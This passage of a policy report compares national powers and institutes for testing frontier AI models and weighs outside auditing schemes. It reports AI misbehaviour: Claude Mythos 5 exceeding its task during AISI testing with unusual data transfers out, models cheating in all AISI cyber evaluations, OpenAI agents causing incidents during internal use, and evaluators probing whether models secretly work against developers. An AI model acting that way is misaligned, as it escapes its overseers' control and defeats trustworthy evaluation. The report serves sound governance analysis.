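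An index that measures how well the law protects people can reasonably credit member states with EU law. A resident of Malta benefits if the AI Office makes a developer fix a dangerous model, and a separate testing unit in each of the 27 member states would waste scarce engineers. But this credit doesn't mean that Malta's own authority could test the model, or that the EU could carry out 27 evaluations at once. Scoring the EU as a single jurisdiction, as Prabhakar and colleagues do, avoids counting the AI Office more than once. Each national authority could then have a separate score for the systems it supervises.

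Some of the necessary information should already exist. The AI Act requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on the money and staff of their national authorities, and on whether these are adequate. Although countries would be assessing themselves, their reports would be more informative about national capacity than the text of the Act, which is the same for all 27.

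## What regulators and safety institutes can check in Britain, the United States and Asia

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has years of experience testing frontier models but no legal power to obtain one, which is nearly the reverse of the European Union's position. Elsewhere, some authorities can demand reports but can't test models, while others test models mainly for things other than dangerous abilities.

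### Britain: experienced testers who have to ask

No British body has a specific power to demand a developer's records on the grounds that its model might be dangerous. The data protection regulator can demand information about the use of personal data, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from the online services it supervises, but neither power was designed for checking a developer's claims about cyberattacks.

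AISI instead works by agreement with developers. Beaumont (2025) writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have signed memoranda with the British government that include commitments to work with the institute, and that a partnership with Google DeepMind allows the two sides to share data. Beaumont, AISI's director at the time, thought developers kept cooperating because the institute's tests were rigorous and reproducible. Developers also get free help, since joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards.

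The institute is well funded by the standards of such bodies, with an advertised budget of £66 million a year. The government describes the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

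By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes methods much more demanding than automatically marked questions, including simulated networks, attacks on safeguards by human experts, and trials that compare people with and without a model's help. In one trial, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for a virology task. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI has therefore shown that a public body can produce the kind of evidence a regulator would need to decide whether a model gives "meaningful help".

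But the *Trends Report* mostly combines results across models, and its stated aim is to show trends rather than compare particular models or developers. It also withholds the details of high-risk tests. Both choices are reasonable, but they prevent readers from using the report to check a specific developer's claims about a specific model.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's cyber test of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, does allow such a check. OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities against its own thresholds. It defines a model as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. It rated the later GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch.

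Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which testers can safely stage attacks. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy had no planted way in and followed many good practices in cyber defence. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The aim, according to the technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a route into such a network by itself.

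| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs put the 95% lower bound on the true success rate on this network at about 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs, so how to interpret it depends partly on why those runs stopped. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

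The 23 successful runs would have cost about $6,700 in total if each had cost its model's median, a small amount compared with the five months of specialist work that went into the network.

A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this as a head start and notes that no security team was watching the network. The success rate might have been lower without the error, and lower still against people who could respond. OpenAI's definition refers to "hardened" targets, and it is debatable whether a network with such an error fully qualifies. AISI nevertheless concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models.

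*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, had reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The model's success rate on evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these tasks measure how well a model avoids detection, they cover what Zero Energy left out. The two evaluations may not conflict, because they used different targets and there is no agreed standard for a hardened one. Still, a regulator who read only one of them could get the wrong impression.

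AISI had switched off both models' cyber safeguards, so the results are strong evidence of what the models can do but don't show whether the safeguards in the public version work.

OpenAI had also given GPT-6.2 Astra its most serious rating, so AISI's tests confirmed what the company had already acknowledged. If OpenAI had rated the model one level lower, the same twelve runs would have been evidence against its claim, but AISI could not have delayed the launch. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the public saw the results about two weeks after that.

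A test like this also quickly becomes too easy. According to AISI's account of Zero Energy, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. AISI then built harder networks, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected Zero Energy to last a lot longer. When every run succeeds, testers can still compare models by time and cost, but they need a harder network to find the limit of what a model can do.

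### Seventeen days without early access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) might not have received GPT-6.2 Astra in time if OpenAI had launched it a few weeks earlier. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Reuters reported that the administration wanted to secure American systems first (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, carried by Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

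The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The developers may also have had their own reasons for not submitting models. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in about a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

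Seventeen days is longer than AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a request of that length could cover the whole period available for pre-release testing. The request came from a friendly government and required no change in either country's law.

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during the test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around 1 October. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in the meantime it restricted the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them. Britain's ability to check claims about dangerous cyber abilities therefore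 depended for some weeks on how quickly one organisation could repair its own security. A country starting its first testing programme today would also have to secure its test systems.

The AI Security Institute tests models and also publishes its methods and findings on its blog. In July 2026 it described how its staff attack the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents, and reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It also found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability. These posts would help another country's regulator even if that regulator did no testing of its own. For example, it would know to ask whether a developer had stopped its model at a step limit.

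British politicians disagree more about what to add to the institute than about its skill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory powers to obtain models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a release. It suggests several remedies that would work together, such as a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

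In October the government announced its own measures, including changes to legislation and incident response (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The committee still listed the missing powers in its report of 18 November, so the announcement had not supplied them. New powers would also leave a scientific problem unsolved. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

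### The United States: voluntary testing and informal pressure

AISI's counterpart in the US federal government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It can't compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release.

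CAISI tests models by agreement with developers, as AISI does. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. Testers need such access to check a claim that a model can't do something. CAISI can also draw on experts elsewhere in the government who know classified attack methods.

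Its budget has been much smaller than AISI's. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. Most of those 40 evaluations are not public, so outsiders can't tell how thorough they were or how often a developer's claim failed.

Voluntary agreements can still lead developers to fix problems. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined with another technique to take over a user's session. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. The company had good reason to act, because the weaknesses were easy to fix and could have embarrassed it. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of a voluntary agreement, because the developer would lose a great deal by accepting the finding.

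CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and in July 2026 it and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so a government can test them and publish the results without the developer's permission. The results may also suit American officials who want to show that their country is ahead, but that isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

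The White House has more influence over releases than CAISI does. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer may therefore have passed the government's tests without outsiders knowing what the tests were.

In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, and that it had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of the CNBC report). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes these reported decisions as a shift of power from the companies to the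 government.

These requests seem to work, since one in September was enough to cut off an allied government's testers. The United States may therefore be better able in practice than the EU to hold back a model after a worrying test, although it has no law for the purpose. But outsiders cannot see what test result would lead to a request, and developers have no formal way to contest one. The administration can also reverse itself within weeks. Its September accord with six companies, which asks them to hire outside auditors, is voluntary too.

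### California and New York: reports without testers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on frontier models. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

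In the cyber case, California would therefore get a public summary of the forty-page report, from which the developer could remove trade secrets and sensitive security information. The developer must keep the complete version for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models the developer uses internally. This reporting is an advantage over a law that covers only products on sale, since OpenAI's agents caused both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents during internal use.

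The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or make a developer repeat a test. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can subpoena records in an investigation. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that ran 120 attempts and reported only the best 50 could be violating it. But the attorney general would first need a reason to investigate. That would most likely come from an employee, and the law protects certain staff who report serious dangers.

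New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the law similar to California's. The amended law creates a small office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and charge developers for its costs.

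| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Body that receives information | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
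| Power to test a model | None | None |

New York's office is more likely to become good at reading safety reports, because it will have a single subject and its own income, and it belongs to a department that has supervised banks and insurers for years. Its competence will depend more on whether it hires engineers than on anything in the text of the law.

SB 53's penalties are low. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's strictest duties, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Under the EU's AI Act, the larger company could owe 3% of its revenue. Bad publicity would probably cost it far more than California's fine.

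The definitions are also narrow. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Several kinds of critical incident count only if someone has died or been injured. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal might well have fallen outside the duty to report, although regulators could learn the most from that sort of event.

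Neither state can stop a release because of a bad test result. California's planned system of certified outside assessors could eventually give its officials better evidence than a company's own summary.

### China: compulsory tests, mostly of what a model says

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has the legal power to demand evidence and some experience with testing. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch. The 2023 rules also let officials inspect providers, which must explain their training data and algorithms and give technical support.

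The provider normally does the assessment itself or hires a firm to do it. China set out the method in a 2024 technical standard, which it turned into a recommended national standard the next year. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so that companies cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

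The company submits the results, its keyword lists and its question bank to a provincial office of the regulator. Officials can then try the service themselves. In 2024, the Financial Times reported that they had put batches of questions to models and had sent a team to one company's office to audit its model. The company can't lawfully launch the service if the regulator is dissatisfied. Hundreds of services have been through the process.

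This is, however, a weak check on a frontier safety claim. Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern content, such as material that threatens state power, discriminates or infringes someone's rights. A model could pass without anyone checking whether it can break into a hardened network. The pass mark is also much lower than a claim about dangerous help would require. A service that gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions would pass, whereas the developer in the cyber case might claim a failure rate of less than one in 1,000. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally.

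In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of many models for risks that included cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory builds models itself and has no power over other developers. China's regulator has strong powers but focuses on a narrower range of risks. Because the state funds the laboratory and can instruct most Chinese companies, it could probably combine the laboratory's testing with the regulator's powers faster than most governments could, though outsiders might not learn of it.

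### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, to set up a system for handling safety incidents, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, and adds other conditions.

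If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order the company to stop or correct the violation. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country to whom the ministry can address its demands. In the cyber case, the ministry could probably obtain the records of every attempt. The European Commission can also demand a version of the model without refusals, but the Act doesn't clearly give the ministry that power.

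The law's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which would be serious for a small Korean company but trivial for a frontier developer. The Government AI Readiness Index nonetheless treats the law's fines as heavy. The Korean government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For now, the ministry's best means of persuasion are its orders and the publicity they would attract.

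South Korea has a separate AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 at a public research institute for electronics and telecommunications and planned to grow to about 30 people. The Act gives it a legal basis, and the same ministry oversees both the institute and the law. A Korean official who doubted a developer's report could therefore consult the institute's engineers. This arrangement is sensible and quite rare, but the institute's small staff would have trouble reproducing something like Zero Energy. There is also hardly any public record yet of the ministry using its powers on a frontier model.

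Japan's AI promotion law, fully in force since September 2025, requires businesses to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, give guidance, and publish what it finds. A bad result would lead to a discussion with the developer and perhaps damage its reputation somewhat.

Voluntary cooperation may work better in Japan than elsewhere, since companies there often follow official guidance without a legal order. It is less clear why an American developer would hand over an unreleased model. Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in February 2024, has published guides to safety evaluation and red teaming, and has worked more on methods than on judging particular models. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government said it would soon double that number and eventually aim for about 200,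 roughly the size of Britain's institute. If that happens, Japan, like Britain, will have skilled testers but no power to compel developers to cooperate.

### Singapore and India

Singapore has no general AI law and relies on voluntary frameworks. Its AI Safety Institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre started in 2022 with S$50 million of public money for research on trustworthy technology. Another public body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched AI Verify, a set of tests that companies can run on their own systems, and later released a toolkit for testing language models.

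These tools help companies test finished applications, such as a bank or hospital checking whether its chatbot leaks data. They do not give anyone in government a right to examine the model behind the application. Singapore is small and hosts none of the leading developers, so it would gain little from threatening them. Its officials have instead focused on test methods that others might adopt.

In March 2024, India's IT ministry told large platforms to get explicit government permission before offering undertested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend using existing law, such as data protection and online platform rules, and advise against a separate AI law for now.

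India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute is a network of universities and other partners with a small centre, and much of its work concerns problems that matter in India, such as bias and deepfakes. Because its research is spread across this network, it has no single team that could receive an unreleased model and test it within two weeks.

### Where skill and power meet

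The table includes the European Union for comparison. The powers and tests listed concern dangerous abilities in frontier models unless otherwise noted.

| Jurisdiction | Who can demand evidence | Who can test | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | AI Office and its contractors; no published test by early October | Required changes, withdrawal, large fines |
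| Britain | Nobody | AISI, by agreement | Advice to the developer, publication |
| United States (federal) | Nobody, under a specific law | CAISI, by agreement | A fix by the developer, informal pressure from the White House |
| California and New York | State officials, within limits | Nobody | Modest fines for breaking the reporting rules |
| China | Internet regulator | Internet regulator for content; state-backed researchers for dangerous abilities | No launch, or suspension of a service, on content grounds |
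| South Korea | Science ministry | A small institute under the same ministry | Orders, with very low fines |
| Japan | Nobody with power to penalise a refusal | An institute that is expanding | Guidance, publicity |
| Singapore and India | Nobody, under a specific law | University-based institutes, mostly on methods and applications | Advice |

In most of these places, the people who know how to test a frontier model work for a body that can't require developers to provide one. This is true of AISI and CAISI, which have the longest public records of such tests. The American states that impose legal duties on frontier developers have no testers. The European Union is the main exception, at least formally.

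The separation may be partly deliberate, and there is a case for it. A developer may show more to a tester that can't fine it, because it has less to fear. AISI obtained an unreleased model with its safeguards off, about as much access as the European Commission can legally demand for an ordinary capability test. Regulators also need to act predictably and defend their decisions in court, while testers need to try odd ideas and change their methods every few months.

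That case is weaker than it was before September 2026. The White House's request showed that a developer's goodwill isn't enough when its own government objects. Voluntary testing has also mostly produced findings that developers could accept, such as weaknesses they could fix or a rating they had already given themselves. No developer has yet publicly insisted that its model is safe after a voluntary government test suggested otherwise.

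A legislature could close the gap by putting both jobs in one body, or it could leave the testers where they are and give a regulator the power to obtain a model on their behalf and a duty to act on what they find. South Korea comes closest to the second option, because one ministry oversees both jobs. Britain could adopt it with fairly little new hiring, but California would have to recruit engineers first.

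Regulators also have less legal power over developers based in other countries. A British or Korean law could make testing a condition of selling a model locally, but it would be hard to apply to a model that an American company uses only internally. No government has tested what happens when a foreign law requires a developer to hand over a model and the developer's own government asks it not to.

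## Outside auditors and testing shared between countries

A regulator that can't test a frontier model itself can rely on another country's testing body or on a third-party auditor, meaning an organisation outside both the developer and the government. It then has to trust the tester instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the regulator can tell a good test from a poor one.

### The case for private auditors

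Brundage and colleagues note that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI. They don't think publishing more information would be enough, because developers have good reasons to keep many details secret and the rest takes expertise to interpret. An auditor can read the secret material and publish only its conclusions. In the cyber case, the auditor could study the records of all fifty attempts and report whether the developer's claim holds, without giving anything useful to hackers or competitors.

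A public body with confidentiality duties could do the same, so the argument for private auditors depends on skill, capacity and speed. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments for these. A private firm can pay engineers market salaries and change its methods quickly, and regulators in many countries could use the same audit. This argument is strong in most countries but weaker in Britain, where AISI has hired good engineers on public pay.

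Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might gain business from it. But its conditions are fairly strict. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the developer's.

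### The case for public testers

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in areas such as aircraft, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts and computer security at nuclear plants. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing when information is sensitive, claims are expensive to check, the risks are uncertain, and a failure could badly hurt third parties. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only assess the auditors.

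A test for dangerous cyber abilities meets all four conditions. It may draw on classified attack methods, the test network can take months to build, nobody knows exactly how test results translate into real attacks, and the victims would be people who never dealt with the developer. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They would leave most black-box tests, and audits of a company's governance and security, to private firms under public oversight.

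They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They call the figure a rough first approximation, partly because the size of an industry doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. AISI is already within that range with about 200 staff, while the EU's two enforcement units are well below it with 71 people between them.

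The nine cases show how governments divide the work but not which division works best, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective the audits were. They assumed that a regime works well if its auditors suit its conditions. Aviation is an awkward example of heavy public involvement, since the US aviation regulator delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

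Both proposals would use public and private auditors, but they differ mainly on who should run the deepest tests. If a government can hire as well as Britain has, it should probably run them itself, partly because it can use secret intelligence about attackers. Otherwise, it would get better evidence from a competent private team than from its own inexperienced one.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

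The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and each developer must pay one of them for oversight. In the cyber case, the government might rule that a model must not raise a non-expert's chance of breaking into a company network by more than 20 percentage points. The licensed regulators would then compete to find the best way of checking this, and could lose their licences for poor work. This would let officials set the goal without knowing how to test for it, and let testers update their methods without waiting for a new law.

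But competition can also reward leniency. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that in current proposals of this kind the developer would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. Suppose four out of five licensed firms would reject the forty-page report because its elicitation was weak. The developer can hire the fifth, and the other four learn that they lose customers by being strict. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government can recognise lax work before it leads to a disaster.

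There is good evidence that payment affects what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings re-checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Testing an AI model is harder than measuring emissions, but a government could copy the payment rules without understanding AI.

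The AI Frontiers essay favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk of a cyberattack loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire good testers and charge careless developers more. The regulator would mainly have to check that each developer had a policy and that the insurer could pay, and an agency with as few as two lawyers could do that.

Insurance works less well for the largest risks. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion in capital can't lose more than its capital, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it has a financial reason to care about just a tenth of the risk. Insurers also have hardly any past catastrophes to help them estimate the odds. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have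 asked governments to settle whether policies can exclude AI-related risks, which suggests that some would rather not cover them.

American legislators have mostly chosen licensed auditors. According to the AI Frontiers essay, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations that audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely. A Californian bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed.

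### Six companies and a deadline

The largest current trial of outside auditing is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. In December, the companies agreed on dates for these layers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

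| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
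| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, and each company will have its own internal standards. The auditor's task is also open to interpretation. In the cyber case, the auditor could confirm that the developer ran its fifty attempts according to its own procedures, or could build a different network and attack it. Either might count as assessing whether the controls work. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers gives a regulator the right to read it.

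This is still more than most of the six companies had promised before. A board that learns of a serious fault from an outsider will find it hard to ignore, if only because shareholders could later sue. The accord also leaves open turning its measures into law, although Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord contains no answer to her question.

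On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for their assessors to work inside the company. These agreements give an early indication of what such auditing might look like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

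The contracts show how much control a company can keep. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot:

- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

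The public report was not allowed to include results about internal models, so a regulator that read only that report would learn nothing about the kind of model behind the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents.

Other terms protect the assessors. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing and equipment, and will publish which access requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. However, Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

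Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors will probably still learn much more than an outside tester with an ordinary account. But the terms depend on what each organisation could negotiate, so a regulator would have to read all four contracts to know how far to trust each organisation's report.

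### Whether auditors should need a licence

Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress that differed from the FRONTIER Act, and Politico published it on 16 October. Evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The government could block a model only if it proved in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a provision that would have overridden some state laws.

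The case against licensing is reasonable. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a slow licensing process could exclude some of them for a year or more. A government could also use licences to keep out testers it dislikes. This worry is realistic, since Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

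Without licensing, though, a developer could hire anyone who called themselves an evaluator, and a court would have to decide afterwards how far to trust the report. The government's high burden of proof would make this worse, because the government couldn't insist on competent auditors to produce the excellent evidence it would need to block a model. A light registration system might avoid both problems by letting new firms start work immediately and letting a public body remove those that did bad work from the register.

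Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have held talks about an industry organisation that would test models before release, following a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis based his proposal on the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Such an organisation would have the expertise, but somebody outside the industry would still have to check that it wasn't too lenient with its members.

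### What a regulator needs in order to judge an audit

Whichever system a country chooses, its regulator needs the complete audit report, not just the published version. It also needs the auditor's working records, the contract, and a chance to question the testers. The European Commission could probably demand these from a developer under the AI Act. California's attorney general could subpoena them, but only in an investigation.

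The regulator then needs people who can tell what an auditor failed to do. A good lawyer could find out whether the developer paid for the audit or restricted it, but only an engineer who has run similar tests is likely to notice that the auditor tested the model without a basic hacking tool or stopped trying after a day. Stein and colleagues recommend that safety institutes carry out some audits themselves, partly because doing audits builds the competence to review them.

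The regulator can also repeat some of the audits. Suppose an auditor does six a year, two of them carelessly. If the regulator repeats one at random, it has a one in three chance of picking a careless one, and if it repeats two, it has a 60% chance of picking at least one (1 − 4/6 × 3/5). Because there are so few frontier models, even a small unit could keep auditors fairly careful, provided they don't know in advance which audits it will repeat.

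A cheaper method is to test the auditors. Engineers can train an openly available model to show a skill only when it receives a particular instruction, then ask each auditor to find out what the model can do. An auditor who finds nine of ten hidden skills is clearly better than one who finds three. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, however, as the 95% confidence interval for the first auditor's detection rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. An auditor who finds planted skills may also miss those that develop naturally. But the exercise needs no cooperation from developers, and perhaps half a dozen engineers could run it.

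These engineers would also have to keep learning. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A regulator that hired well in 2026 and then stopped testing might therefore be unable to judge an audit by 2028.

### Tests that governments run together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together public bodies that test AI or plan to. Until late 2025, it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has published three joint testing exercises.

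The American, British and Singaporean institutes published the pilot in November 2024. It covered a model's general knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in how institutes ran the same test affected the scores, so a gap of a few points between two countries' results may reflect the testers' settings.

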